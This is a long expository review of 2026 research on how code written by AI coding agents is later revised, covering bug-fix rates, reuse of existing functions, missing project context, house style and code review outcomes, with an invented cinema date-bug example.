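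Keyword rules systematically overcount bug fixes. One commit to the lingo.dev project has the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". It restyles 128 lines that Devin wrote, so it is tidying, but the rules count it as a bug fix because the message contains the word "fix". Across the dataset, the rules labelled 584 commits as bug fixes that all three models labelled as something else. Only 57 commits that all three models labelled as bug fixes were labelled as something else by the rules.

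Another mistake can make AI and human code seem to differ when they don't. Software may search for "auth" as a sign of security work. If it also matches those letters inside longer words, it will find them in "Co-authored-by", the phrase that credits an agent in a commit message. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, this raised the share of changes counted as preventive work (testing and security) from 3.9% to 29.7% for agent code and from 3.5% to 18.8% for human code.

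Rahman and colleagues then applied Xia and Miller's test for corrective changes to their own data. The hazard ratio was 0.68 with keyword labels, which would mean that agent-written lines need fixing less often than human ones, and 1.37 with the models' labels, which would mean they need fixing more often. Neither figure was statistically significant.

This doesn't overturn Xia and Miller's result. Their classifier used rules first and a language model for unclear commits, and it agreed very closely with a researcher's labels on 100 commits (kappa 0.94). Of the two re-run estimates, 1.37 deserves more weight because the models' labels match people's far better than the keyword labels do. It is also close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. A modest excess of fixes remains likely but unproven, because the re-run used too little data to confirm a difference of that size.

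The share of changes that are fixes is more settled. After Rahman and colleagues corrected for the models' known mistakes, bug fixes made up 24.0% of changes to code from supervised agents, 24.4% for Devin and 23.6% for human code. In the hand-labelled sample, the shares were 28.1% for supervised agents and 21.1% for people, but this gap disappeared in the thousands of commits outside that sample.

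### Tidying, extending and deleting

Xia and Miller found that agent-written lines were about half as likely as human lines to be changed in commits made mainly for style or formatting (ratio 0.48, interval 0.33 to 0.68). If AI-written code broke coding standards more often, we would expect the opposite. Refactoring also changed agent lines less often, though that difference could be chance. In Sawada and colleagues' data, style changes made up 4.9% of the commits to agents' files and 4.0% of those to human files, and refactoring was about equally common in both.

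Devin is a partial exception. Of the first changes to Devin's lines, 14.2% were to names, fixed values or formatting, compared with 7.0% for supervised agents and 5.8% for people. Rahman and colleagues' structural count leaves these changes out. Devin's higher share fits the lingo.dev commit, though changing a value is not always tidying. None of these comparisons includes tidying that reviewers ask for before a merge.

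The evidence on extensions is mixed. Sawada and colleagues found that new features accounted for 21.8% of later commits to agents' files and 15.1% of those to human files. They suggest that the agents' code often covered too few of the requirements, so developers had to add the rest. Exploration or a healthy new feature that keeps growing would produce the same pattern. Xia and Miller found that feature work was, if anything, less likely to change agent-written lines than human ones (ratio 0.71, interval 0.49 to 1.02). Both results can hold if developers often extend an agent's file by adding new lines next to the old ones.

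In Rahman and colleagues' counts, deletions of single lines or whole files made up about 36% of the changes to supervised agents' code, 40% for Devin's and 41% for people's. These figures don't suggest that AI-written code is mostly throwaway code, which we would expect developers to delete more often than human code. However, they leave out any experiments that developers threw away before a merge.

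### Who makes the later changes?

People make most of the later changes to files that agents create. In Sawada and colleagues' sample, people made 83.2% of the later commits to agent-created files and 93.0% of those to human-created files. Rahman and colleagues tracked lines instead of files and found a similar pattern, with people making 87.7% of the commits that modified agent-written code.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues got a very different figure for verified fixes. Of 263 fixes to agents' merged PRs, 69.6% came from the same agent, 27.4% from a person and the rest from other agents or bots. The same agent's share was 95.0% for Copilot, 72.7% for Devin and 59.2% for Codex. "The same agent" means the same product, and a developer may well have told it to make the fix.

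The main reason for the disagreement is that few later changes are verified fixes. For example, an agent might create a file that later receives ten commits. In the first week the agent fixes a fault in its own code, and over the next six months people make nine commits to add features, update documentation and rename things. People would then have made 90% of the later commits, even though the agent made 100% of the verified fixes.

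Rahman and colleagues checked how much of the gap comes from the period and the unit of counting. When they counted follow-up PRs within 30 days, as Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had done, agents made 25.5% of the follow-ups to Devin's code and 13.3% of those to supervised agents' code. The figure for Devin's code is well above the one for the whole period, but people still made three-quarters of the follow-ups. Rahman and colleagues could not identify verified fixes in their data, and they suspect this explains most of the remaining difference.

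Two other features of the data probably widen the gap. AIDev includes only a small selection of human PRs, so it misses many human fixes, which raises the agents' share in Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' results. Sawada and colleagues credited a commit to an agent only if the committer's name was an agent's account, so a repair that an agent wrote but a developer committed under their own name counted as human work. They also left out Codex for this reason, whereas Codex accounts for nearly half of the 263 verified fixes.

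Xia and Miller's result falls between the two. They found that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent-written lines. They counted lines, so one large repair by an agent can outweigh many small ones by people. They also included commits that credit an agent as co-author, and followed projects until May 2026, by which time agents may have been doing more of all kinds of work.

People do some of the later fixing. Xia and Miller compared months within each project and found that when agents' share of the code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher, and about 9% higher among human commits alone. This is a correlation, and a project preparing for a release might both use agents more and fix more bugs.

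The timing of agents' changes to their own code gives some support to the idea of early, unfinished work. The median change came 2.8 days after the merge for Devin and 42 days after for Copilot. Rahman and colleagues read 20 such commits from each agent. Fourteen of Devin's continued the original PR's feature or fix, or moved on to the next in a series of similar PRs. Only six of Copilot's did, and the rest were later maintenance. The samples are tiny, but Devin's commits look more like work done in stages than repairs of bad code.

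### What goes wrong, according to developers

Commit categories give little information about why code needed changing. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) is more detailed and lists 87 types of problem that developers blamed on AI-written code. The researchers searched GitHub for commit messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and inspected 914, of which 230 were relevant. They also read 299 shared ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologised, and interviewed 20 people who use AI coding tools.

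The table groups some of the problem types by the explanation they fit best. The grouping isn't in the catalogue, and some types could go in more than one group. In the table, "API" means a set of functions that a project or library offers for other code to use.

| Explanation | Type of problem | Commits | Conversations | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 | 9 | 10 |
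| Missing context | Wrong path or missing file | 6 | 23 | 0 |
| Missing context | Wrong API used | 8 | 23 | 5 |
| Missing context | Invented value or placeholder | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Standards | Naming, clarity and style | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Exploration, or missing requirements | Incomplete feature | 8 | 27 | 9 |
| None of the three | Unsuitable algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 |
| None of the three | Unhandled special case | 13 | 25 | 6 |
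| None of the three | Broken statement (a syntax error) | 17 | 17 | 1 |

Some cases match the missing-context explanation exactly. In one conversation, the model rebuilt the PromptDescriptorViewer component inside another part of the program, and the developer pointed out that it should have reused the existing one. In the TypeAgent project, Copilot's code called selectRelevantChunks when the correct function was selectChunks. The catalogue also has a type for code that ignores an API the project could have used.

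Many of the most common problems have little to do with the project. Copilot sorted a poll's options alphabetically without being asked. Gemini, Google's model, left out the final underscores in a keyword of CUDA, a language for programming graphics chips, so the code didn't compile. A model could make either mistake even with access to every project file. Problems with what the code does made up 38.8% of all cases, and errors that stop the code from building or running made up about a quarter. Some of these come from missing context, such as calls to functions that don't exist in the project, but many are ordinary programming errors.

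Exploration is hard to find in a catalogue of faults, because a developer who changes their mind has no fault to report. The closest category is incomplete features, and some of these were features the model had written and later removed. In one conversation, the model wrote a method called Yield at the developer's request, then dropped the Yield methods when the developer asked it to support more data types.

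Tufano and colleagues recorded the reason for a problem when it was clear. The most common reason, with 43 cases, was that the prompt described the requirements incompletely. The model lost track of a long conversation in 28 cases, invented an API in 27 and ignored instructions in 24. Developers may have given incomplete requirements because they were still working out what to build, or because they forgot to mention something everyone on the project knows.

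These counts show what kinds of problem occur, but not how often. The researchers found the problems by searching for admissions of fault, so the data include neither code that worked nor a comparison with human code. Eight of the 20 people interviewed thought many of the faults resembled those human developers make.

Comparing commits with conversations shows which problems reach the repository. Unsuitable algorithms appeared in 54 exchanges with ChatGPT but only 7 commits, probably because developers notice a program that does the wrong thing before they save it. Naming and style problems appeared in 14 commits and 3 exchanges. A badly named variable doesn't stop a program from working, so a developer can easily commit it and correct it later.

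## Does missing repository context cause revisions?

Some faults that developers blame on AI-written code, such as a component rebuilt from scratch or a function called by the wrong name, look like the work of someone who doesn't know the project. Experiments from 2026 show that coding agents often work without project information they need, even when they can open every file, and that some of this information isn't in any file. It is harder to show that missing information causes later revisions, because a redundant function that works may stay in a project indefinitely, and reviewers also have to explain the project to human contributors.

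### How a model comes to lack project knowledge

A model's context window is the maximum length of text it can receive for a task. A project with 500,000 lines of code, at about ten tokens a line, would take up five million tokens, five times the size of a one-million-token window. A bigger window helps only partly, because models use a fact less reliably when it sits among a lot of irrelevant text. To guard against this, *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits long code-review discussions into groups of six comments before giving them to a model.

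Someone or something therefore has to choose the text. With a chatbot, the developer chooses what to paste. Other tools use a fixed rule to look up related code before the model starts writing. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a case in which two such tools, AlignCoder and RepoScope, missed a helper function called normpath. AlignCoder adds the five pieces of code most similar to the code in progress, and normpath was not among them. RepoScope follows import statements, the lines that bring in code from other files, and no import led to normpath because it was in the same file as the code in progress.

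Coding agents choose which files to read by listing folders, searching for words and opening files. But a search for "format date" will not find a function called show_day. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests the ability to find the right files separately, with 427 samples from 25 repositories. In one type of task, a tool is given a single edit and must find the other files it affects, which may share few words with it. The benchmark also has 50 real cases where no file is the right answer, and the tools could not reliably tell when to return nothing.

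Some knowledge about a project isn't recorded in any file. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives as examples why a program stops retrying after a certain number of attempts, which team owns a piece of data, which approach the team tried and rejected, and which part of the system is only a prototype. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) quotes a developer who said, "Some context simply is not in the code." The developer would ask the colleague who wrote the code, but the model had no way to do that.

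*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) distinguishes implicit context, which a reader could infer from other information, from tacit context, which is undocumented and which people often can't put into words. Better search can recover implicit context, but tacit context has to come from a person.

### An invented example: two date functions

A cinema in Berlin sells tickets online and stores every screening time in UTC. A function called show_day, in a file of shared tools, converts a stored time to Berlin time and writes out the date. A developer asks a model to add a confirmation email. The model receives only the email file and the ticket file, neither of which mentions show_day, so it writes its own function, format_date, which writes out the date without converting the time.

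The test passes because it uses a screening at 20:00 on a Friday, for which both functions give the same date. The colleague who reviews the PR has forgotten that show_day exists, so the code is merged.

Three weeks later the cinema holds its first late show, at 00:30 on Saturday 6 June. Berlin is two hours ahead of UTC in summer, so the database stores the show as 22:30 on Friday 5 June. The email gives Friday's date, so some customers come a day early. A developer fixes the bug by changing one line of format_date. In July another developer finds both functions, deletes format_date and makes the email code call show_day.

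By then all twelve of the model's lines have been changed or deleted, but none within the first two weeks, so a two-week churn count would be zero. Even with the model missing the same information, the outcome could have been different. If the colleague had remembered show_day, he would have asked for it in review, and the revision would have happened before the merge. If the cinema had never held a late show, both functions might still be there and nobody would have revised anything.

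An agent that searched the shared tools would have found show_day. But suppose customers kept misreading the dates of late shows, so the box-office staff had also agreed to name both days ("the night of Friday 5 to Saturday 6 June"), and nobody had written this down. Even an agent that opened every file would call show_day and print "Saturday 6 June", which is correct, but the manager would still ask for a change.

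### Does AI-written code reuse less of what exists?

If models often miss existing functions, AI-written code should call shared code less and repeat its logic more. Tran and colleagues found signs of this in their records of C++ code at Google. AI-written code contained about twice as many loops as human-written code and made 30 to 40% fewer calls to standard libraries and APIs. For example, finding the largest number in a list would more often be done with a loop that checks each number in turn than by calling a ready-made function, compared with human-written code. The size of the gap is uncertain because the same study's table of ratios puts standard-library use at about 0.4 times the human rate, a 60% drop.

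LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), an article about these results, presents missing codebase context as the root cause. The loop figures are weak evidence for that. The C++ standard library is the same in every project and appears throughout models' training data, so missing project context can't explain why they use it less. Habit is a more likely cause. Tran and colleagues blamed both the default settings of early tools and prompts that lacked context, and in a small test, feedback that named the types of inefficiency but gave no facts about the project reduced the warnings.

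More relevant to this question, they also found that the share of processor time spent in shared libraries fell over the year by 2.3 percentage points for functions written mostly by AI and by 1.3 points for those written mostly by people. The missing-context explanation predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is only about one point.

The evidence on duplication seems at first to point the other way. GitClear's 2025 report described rapid growth in cloned code, but Mao and colleagues found that 13.22% of AI-written code duplicated code in another file, compared with 26.62% of human-written code. Their sample had up to two human files for each AI file, which gave the human files more chances to match each other, but the gap remained when they kept only one human file per AI file.

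This could mean that AI-written code involves less copying, which is usually good, because a mistake in a password check pasted into two files needs two corrections. It could also mean less reuse, which is how Mao and colleagues describe it. A person who copies a project's password check at least knows that it exists. A model that was not given the file containing the check would write a new one with different names and a different order of steps, and the tool Mao and colleagues used, which looks for repeated text, would probably not match the two. The tool would not count a function call as duplication either, so a low figure could come from code that calls shared functions or from code that rewrites them.

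In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked directly for new code that rewrote existing logic, using 617 PRs from crewAI, a Python project with many agent contributions. A model turned each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so that functions with similar jobs get similar numbers even if their text differs. After excluding functions that a developer had only moved or renamed, they compared every new function in each PR with every function already in the project and kept the highest similarity for that PR. The average was 0.287 for agents, 1.87 times the 0.153 for people.

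The two results suggest that AI tools paste less and rewrite more. But the results come from different tools and projects, and the crewAI comparison covers only one repository. It also keeps only the highest score in each PR, so a PR that adds ten functions has ten chances of a high score, and the averages don't adjust for this. Two functions can also be similar for good reasons, such as when the framework requires every plug-in to have the same structure.

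### What if the agent can search the whole repository?

Much of this evidence is about tools that could not search a project. Most of the AI-written code in Mao and colleagues' sample came from chatbots. The Google figures include completion tools built for speed and cover a year in which the company replaced its models several times. Current agents can open any file, so they can find functions that already exist.

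Supplying code from other files helps. In *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026), models given such code through a fixed lookup did better than models given none. With a more complete lookup, one small model's errors shifted from code that didn't fit together towards code that ran but behaved wrongly. The models in these tests could not search again when something was missing, as agents can.

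Agents still miss much of the code they need. *ContextBench* (2026) contains 1,136 tasks from 66 repositories, each based on a real bug report or request. Experienced developers started from the accepted solution and marked the existing code a programmer would need to write it. On a subset of 500 tasks, five agents running GPT-5 found between 46% and 61% of the marked lines, and only 20% to 32% of the lines they collected were marked. The agent with the simplest tools, which could only run basic commands, found the most marked lines.

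Models that found more of the needed code tended to solve more tasks, but the link was loose. With the simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 31% of the marked lines and solved 36% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 59% and solved 53%. GPT-5 found slightly more, 61%, but solved fewer, 47%. Four models are too few to separate the effect of finding code from general ability. Agents also left some of the code they collected unused in the final answer, from 18% for GPT-5 to 44% for Mistral's Devstral 2. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

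*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer jobs. It used 75 chains of five requests, built from five established Python libraries, and ran four models in each of two agent programs. Each request started a fresh session, but the agent's code from earlier requests stayed in the project. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a reference solution for every request, and the agent was expected to reuse the functions that this solution called. The requests never named the library's own functions. The table averages the eight pairings of model and agent program, and counts a function as "opened" if the agent read at least one line of it.

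| What Ma and colleagues measured | First request | Fifth request |
|---|---|---|
| Listed library functions that the agent opened | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Listed library functions that the agent called | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Listed functions of its own that the agent called | 83.9% (second request) | 69.1% |
| Chains in which the agent had rewritten existing logic | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The agents opened far less of the library as the work went on, but they called its functions almost as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agents picked up the calls from their own earlier code.

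The agents' failure to reuse their own earlier functions is more telling, because missing information can't explain it. The request listed these functions and encouraged their reuse, and the agents opened nearly all of them, yet by the fifth request they failed to call about three in ten. When the request gave one agent the full source code of its earlier work but didn't encourage reuse, the agent reused 29% of the functions, about the same as with no information (30%). The share of tests that passed barely changed over the five requests, so a team that relied on tests would not have noticed the duplicates.

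The experiment makes reuse harder than it is in practice. Ma and colleagues deleted the project's history and tests so that agents couldn't look up answers, but a working agent has both, and tests often show how a project expects its code to behave. The experiment also had no human comparison group, and a good programmer might have passed over some of the functions used in the reference solutions too. By the fifth request, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash had rewritten existing logic in 25% to 33% of its chains, compared with 51% to 69% for the other models, so better models can reduce at least part of the problem.

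### Knowledge that search does not find

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, estimated how many failures would remain if an agent always found the code it needed. They used a benchmark of specialised projects whose conventions are unlikely to appear in a model's training data. An agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 that could open every file passed all the tests on 19.1% of the tasks. Giving it the source code of every function used in the correct solution raised the pass rate by a fifth, to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of what it had learned about those functions raised the rate by another 4.8% in relative terms, but more than three-quarters of the tasks still failed.

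Some of those tasks may have been too hard for the model. Jiang and colleagues examined one in detail. The agent had to set up a system that answers questions by first finding relevant passages of text. The system converts each question and passage into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match. Another part of the program puts every question into a fixed template before converting it, so the passages need the same template, but the agent converted them without it. The agent also failed to register a function in a shared directory where later stages of the program look it up, so those stages would use a default model without warning. The code ran without errors but failed every test. The agent never looked for either rule.

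Jiang and colleagues call such rules tacit, but by the earlier distinction these two are implicit. Nobody had written "use the template on both sides", yet the code that handles questions does use it, and a careful reader could have worked out the rest. The researchers' method also infers rules from existing code, by having an agent rewrite functions and compare the results with the originals. The recovered rules raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 16% to 43%, but raised Qwen3.6-Plus's by less than two percentage points. Two engineers sorted 75 of the rules and found that 35% concerned application logic, 24% how to use particular APIs, 23% unstated agreements between parts of the program, and 15% error handling.

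Past review discussions are harder to recover because they sit outside the project's files. Yu and colleagues describe a case from Django, a framework for building websites, in which a database search returned duplicate results. A developer added a call to distinct(), which removes duplicates, and the project accepted the patch because it passed the tests. Developers later reverted it because it failed on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The problem stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different fix from the original. When Yu and colleagues gave the original report to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used distinct() and passed every test. A human newcomer to the project could easily have made the same mistake, as the first developer did.

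Yu and colleagues collected 1,787 links between such design rules and 495 issues in six projects. Three models voted on whether each AI-written patch followed the rules, and their verdicts matched those of human experts in about 81% of a sample. Across seven combinations of agent and model, 36% to 43% of patches broke at least one applicable rule. Test results were almost no help in identifying these patches (Cramér's V of at most 0.12). Yu and colleagues emphasise that no more than about half of the patches fully complied, but that figure counts patches to which no rules applied as failures, and these made up 13% to 24% of the total.

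Missing knowledge explains only part of this. When Yu and colleagues gave the agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their patches, violations fell but stayed above 30%. Four models working on the same issues broke 377 different rules between them, and only 35 of those were broken by all four. If the models failed only because they lacked the same information, their violations should have overlapped more, although different patches are also subject to different rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites another experiment in which the tasks themselves stated structural requirements, such as which layer of a program may read the database. As the number of requirements rose, the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 percentage points on average.

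Whether better models will close the remaining gap is disputed. Kelly Blincoe, a software engineering researcher at the University of Auckland, told LeadDev that she expects AI-generated code to keep improving but architectural fit to remain a problem. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* acknowledges that a more capable agent can infer more from the code. Such an agent might have inferred the two rules that Jiang and colleagues' agent missed, but it could not have learned about the Berlin box office by reading the code. Some evidence also suggests that the damage to project structure is small so far. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of architectural smells, or signs of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents.

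### From missing context to revision

Few researchers have traced a gap in a model's knowledge to a revision. The nearest large-scale measure is how often reviewers point to existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, collected 92,042 review comments on agent PRs from 2,034 repositories, with PRs as recent as September 2026. Farrag then used software to check whether each comment named something already in the project that the PR had not touched. In the phoenix project, for example, an agent edited the documentation and a reviewer suggested presenting a function from another file as the usual choice.

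About 6.5% of the comments named existing code in this way, and the true share is probably higher because the software misses many references. The odds rose by about a third (odds ratio 1.35, interval 1.15 to 1.59) for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, which fits the idea that larger projects contain more for an agent to miss. But Farrag found a similar rise for human PRs in the same repositories, and no robust difference between the two. Annie Vella, an engineer at the bank Westpac New Zealand, told LeadDev that people also rewrite tools a colleague has already built, even though they can ask each other.

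The similarity doesn't show that agents know a project as well as people do. Many agent PRs come from the account of a developer on the project, who may have supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt or corrected the code before opening the PR. Comments also don't always lead to revisions.

Missing context may lead to rejection more often than to revision, and studies of merged lines don't count those rejections. Farrag cites a study of Claude Code PRs by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that most rejections with a stated reason reflected the project's context. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, agent PRs with narrow, well-defined tasks generally had higher merge rates than those that required extensive understanding of the project, although the difference shrank in the last of the four periods studied.

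Redundant code may be merged without complaint. Huang and colleagues used a model to classify the emotions in review comments across many Python projects, and found less anger and disgust in comments on agent PRs than on human ones. They infer that reviewers miss the redundancy because the code looks plausible. That is possible, but the comments might just be more polite, and the analysis did not test whether reviewers had noticed any particular duplicate.

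*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes one case of later repair, in librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. Copilot replaced a number in the code with a named constant, DEVICE_INIT_SLEEP_SEC, that the project didn't define. The program failed when it ran, and a maintainer added the definition more than three weeks later. Liu and colleagues also ran automatic checkers before and after each of 302,600 AI-authored commits to find the problems it had introduced. Of the problems they tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The checkers look for general faults, such as undefined names and unsafe commands. They would probably pass the cinema's format_date, which works and looks like a problem only to someone who knows that show_day exists.

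## Do coding standards and house style cause revisions?

The cinema's format_date went wrong because the model lacked a fact about the project. Code can also get the facts right and still not follow the project's coding standards. Developers do revise AI-written code for that reason, but according to the evidence, most of those revisions happen in review, before the merge. At Google, AI-written code broke naming and clarity rules less often than human-written code, which contradicts the broad claim that models ignore house style.

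### Four layers of standards

Standards differ mainly in who, or what, enforces them.

Formatting covers spacing, indentation and line length. Many projects run a formatter, a program that rewrites every file to the same layout when a developer saves or commits it. The formatter then fixes a model's formatting mistakes before a colleague sees them.

Other rules need a checker, also called a linter, which inspects code without running it and reports lines that break a rule, such as an import of a library the file never uses. Pylint, a common checker for Python, has 417 rules, according to *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025). Each project decides which rules apply and can block a merge until the checker finds no violations.

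Checkers only partly enforce naming and idiom, the usual way of expressing something, such as building a list in one line where a beginner would write a loop. A checker can enforce show_day instead of showDay, but it can't detect that the team calls a purchase a "booking" and never an "order".

Design and testing habits include where new code goes, how a function reports an error, and how many tests a change needs. Reviewers enforce most of these from memory. Farrag cites 2014 work by Allamanis and colleagues, who found that many conventions are unwritten and emerge within a codebase, so identifying them requires looking at the whole codebase.

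| Layer | Example at the cinema | What enforces it | Revision to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Lines of at most 100 characters | A formatter | None by a person |
| Checked rules | No unused imports | A checker, which may block the merge | Before the merge, often by the agent itself |
| Naming and idiom | "Booking", never "order" | Reviewers, with some help from a checker | In review, or in a later tidying commit |
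| Design and testing | Every email has a test in German and in English | Reviewers | In review, by rejection, or in later refactoring |

Human revisions should therefore focus on naming, idiom, design and testing. In a project without a formatter or checker, people have to handle all four layers.

### Why models drift towards the common style

A model learns to write code by predicting code from many projects. Without other information, it follows their most common conventions. That usually satisfies a project with common rules, even if the model has never seen those rules. The code is more likely to need revision where a project's rules are unusual.

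METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes two versions of the same text function in its *Research Update* (2025). A person wrote one and an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other, both for stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library. In this one case, the agent matched the project's layout but departed from its design. Both versions put spaces inside brackets and declare variables with "var", a keyword that most new JavaScript avoids. But the agent's version opens with three checks that raise an error if the input has the wrong type, and the human version has none. The agent also wrote its own helper to count characters, while the human version calls an existing function.

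Naming patterns on GitHub are consistent with the idea that language models pull code towards the common style. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compares repositories created in September 2025 whose commit messages suggest language model use with repositories whose messages don't. The two groups differed systematically across 27 naming features, and the differences tended to reinforce what was already common in each programming language. This is only an association, because people who mention models in their commits may simply have different habits.

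People's coding habits may be changing too. *code_transformed* (2025) reports that most models avoid single-letter variable names and names that end in a digit, and that both have become steadily rarer on GitHub. If people are picking up the models' style, fewer new projects will have a house style that models get wrong, though older projects with unusual rules still will.

Early comparisons found more obvious differences. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) describes model-written code that was poorly formatted, made little use of advanced syntax and showed gaps in knowledge of basic Python functions. These findings are now mostly of historical interest because the paper examined the direct output of models that newer ones have long replaced.

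AI-written code that developers have accepted into a project looks much more like the code around it. Mao and colleagues compared AI-written code with human code of similar length, from nearby folders where possible, and found many statistically detectable but small differences in structure and vocabulary. The AI-written files had nearly the same share of blank lines as the human files and a higher share of comments. They suggest that developers had already reworked the model's answers to fit. If so, some of the revision happened in the editor or the chat window and was not recorded in the repository.

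These measures describe the surface of the code and don't test whether it follows a particular project's rules. Cotroneo and colleagues compared more than 500,000 code samples, but they were looking for defects and left out the checkers' rules on style and documentation, so their study can't show whether models follow house style.

### Which rules does AI-written code break at Google?

The best evidence on rules that code checkers enforce comes from Tran and colleagues, who had the checkers' warnings for 10.46 million lines of C++ and Google's records of who wrote each line. For each category of warning, they divided the rate per thousand AI-written lines by the rate per thousand human-written lines, so a ratio above 1 means AI-written code drew more warnings per line. A warning on a line of mixed authorship counted partly towards each rate.

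| Type of warning | AI rate relative to human rate |
|---|---|
| Deprecated or obsolete interfaces | 1.41 |
| Needless copying and use of memory | 1.39 |
| Interface and coupling | 1.15 |
| Dead, redundant or unused code | 0.97 |
| Complicated control flow | 0.92 |
| Policy or compliance violations | 0.91 |
| Clarity and explicitness | 0.86 |
| Outdated language idioms | 0.82 |
| Naming and local documentation | 0.80 |

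Two checks produced 98.95% of the "interface and coupling" warnings. Both concern headers, the files in which C++ programmers list the functions and types that other files may use. One check, misc-include-cleaner, reports files that include headers they don't need or omit headers they do need. The other, misc-definitions-in-headers, reports functions or variables fully defined in a header, which can leave the program with two copies of the same thing. Typical repairs are small, such as adding or deleting a line at the top of a file, although the category's name suggests a serious design fault in which parts of a program depend on each other too much.

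The category made up 44% of warnings on AI-written code and 40% of those on human-written code. Together with needless copying, it accounts for 82% of the excess warnings in the categories where AI-written code did worse. A tool that cleaned up headers and flagged needless copies would therefore remove most of the measured gap.

The ratio for deprecated interfaces fits the idea that models follow common practice. When a team retires an interface, years of older code still call it, and a model trained on that code will call it too. Yet AI-written code used outdated C++ language features less often than human code did. A plausible reason, which Tran and colleagues did not test, is that advice on modern C++ is public and plentiful, while only insiders learn that an internal interface has been retired.

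AI-written code drew a fifth fewer naming warnings than human-written code and about a seventh fewer clarity warnings. So the claim that AI code breaks house style is false for much of what Google's checkers cover, but true for a few specific rules. AI code's advantage in naming and clarity is small in absolute terms, because the two categories together made up only about 10% of the maintainability warnings.

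The claim could still hold for problems the checkers miss. Tran and colleagues counted warnings in the final version that programmers submitted after review, by which time reviewers may already have made them fix badly named functions. Consistent with that, AI-written changes went through 1.24 times as many rounds of review and took 1.19 times as long to merge. But these ratios don't adjust for size, and the median AI-written change was 89 lines long, against 33 for human-written ones. Longer changes give reviewers more to discuss, whatever their style. Tran and colleagues also didn't sort the review comments by subject, so we can't tell from their data how many concerned standards.

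### What do reviewers object to?

Review comments are easier to study in open-source projects, which publish them. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) used a language model to assign one of twelve themes to each of 19,007 comments on pull requests written by AI agents. The model's labels matched a person's on 79% of a test sample.

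| Theme of the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| What the code does, and its logic | 38.5% |
| Restructuring and removing redundancy | 14% |
| Documentation | 11.4% |
| Style and formatting | 10.3% |
| Undoing a change | 10% |
| All other themes | About 16% |

Style was a minor theme, though some comments on restructuring and documentation also concern standards. Haider and Zimmermann did not compare their results with human PRs, and reviewers also make plenty of such comments on human code. Farrag cites two studies of code review from 2009 and 2014, long before agents wrote code. In both, most of the problems or changes that came out of review concerned how easy the code was to read and change rather than what it did.

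In repositories with both human and agent PRs, AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent PRs, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). Haider and Zimmermann don't describe removing such comments, so their figures may partly reflect what AI review tools flag.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) compared 567 Claude Code pull requests (PRs) with 567 human PRs. Projects merged 475 of the agent PRs, and 214 of those changed between the first version and the merge. The researchers classified these revisions by hand. Bug fixes appeared in 47.7% of the revised PRs, documentation changes in 29.0%, refactoring in 27.1% and style changes in 23.4%. A PR could have more than one kind of revision.

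Style revisions appeared in 50 of the 475 merged PRs, or about one in ten. In one case, the agent had left unused imports and variables, and had put imports in the wrong order. A checker had reported these faults, so an agent that ran it could have fixed them before a person reviewed the code. In a refactoring case that involved the project's design, the agent had repeated start-up code in several places, and a reviewer moved it into one shared module.

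Watanabe and colleagues didn't classify the revisions to human PRs, so the one-in-ten figure can't be compared with a human rate. But agent and human PRs went through similar amounts of revision. Projects merged 54.9% of the accepted agent PRs and 58.5% of the human ones without any change, a difference that could be due to chance. Revised PRs of both kinds had a median of two further commits. If breaches of standards added much work in review, agent PRs should have needed noticeably more revision than human ones. In 41% of the revised agent PRs, some of the later commits credit Claude as co-author, so the person who objected often had the model make the changes.

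The stated reasons for rejecting agent PRs rarely involved coding standards. Of 92 rejected PRs, 59 had no explanation. Four were rejected on technical grounds, including one that bypassed the project's own way of converting data for storage. None of the stated reasons involved naming or formatting.

Larger datasets show somewhat more review for AI-written code but don't establish why. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. But *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. Review is the only check on unwritten standards, so a breach in one of the other 5,318 probably went into the main code unless the developer corrected it before opening the pull request.

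### Would maintainers merge it?

In two studies, METR asked whether a project would accept an agent's work without changes. In the first, from August 2025, METR gave 18 real tasks from stdlib-js and Hypothesis, a Python testing library, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the pull requests and judged none ready to merge.

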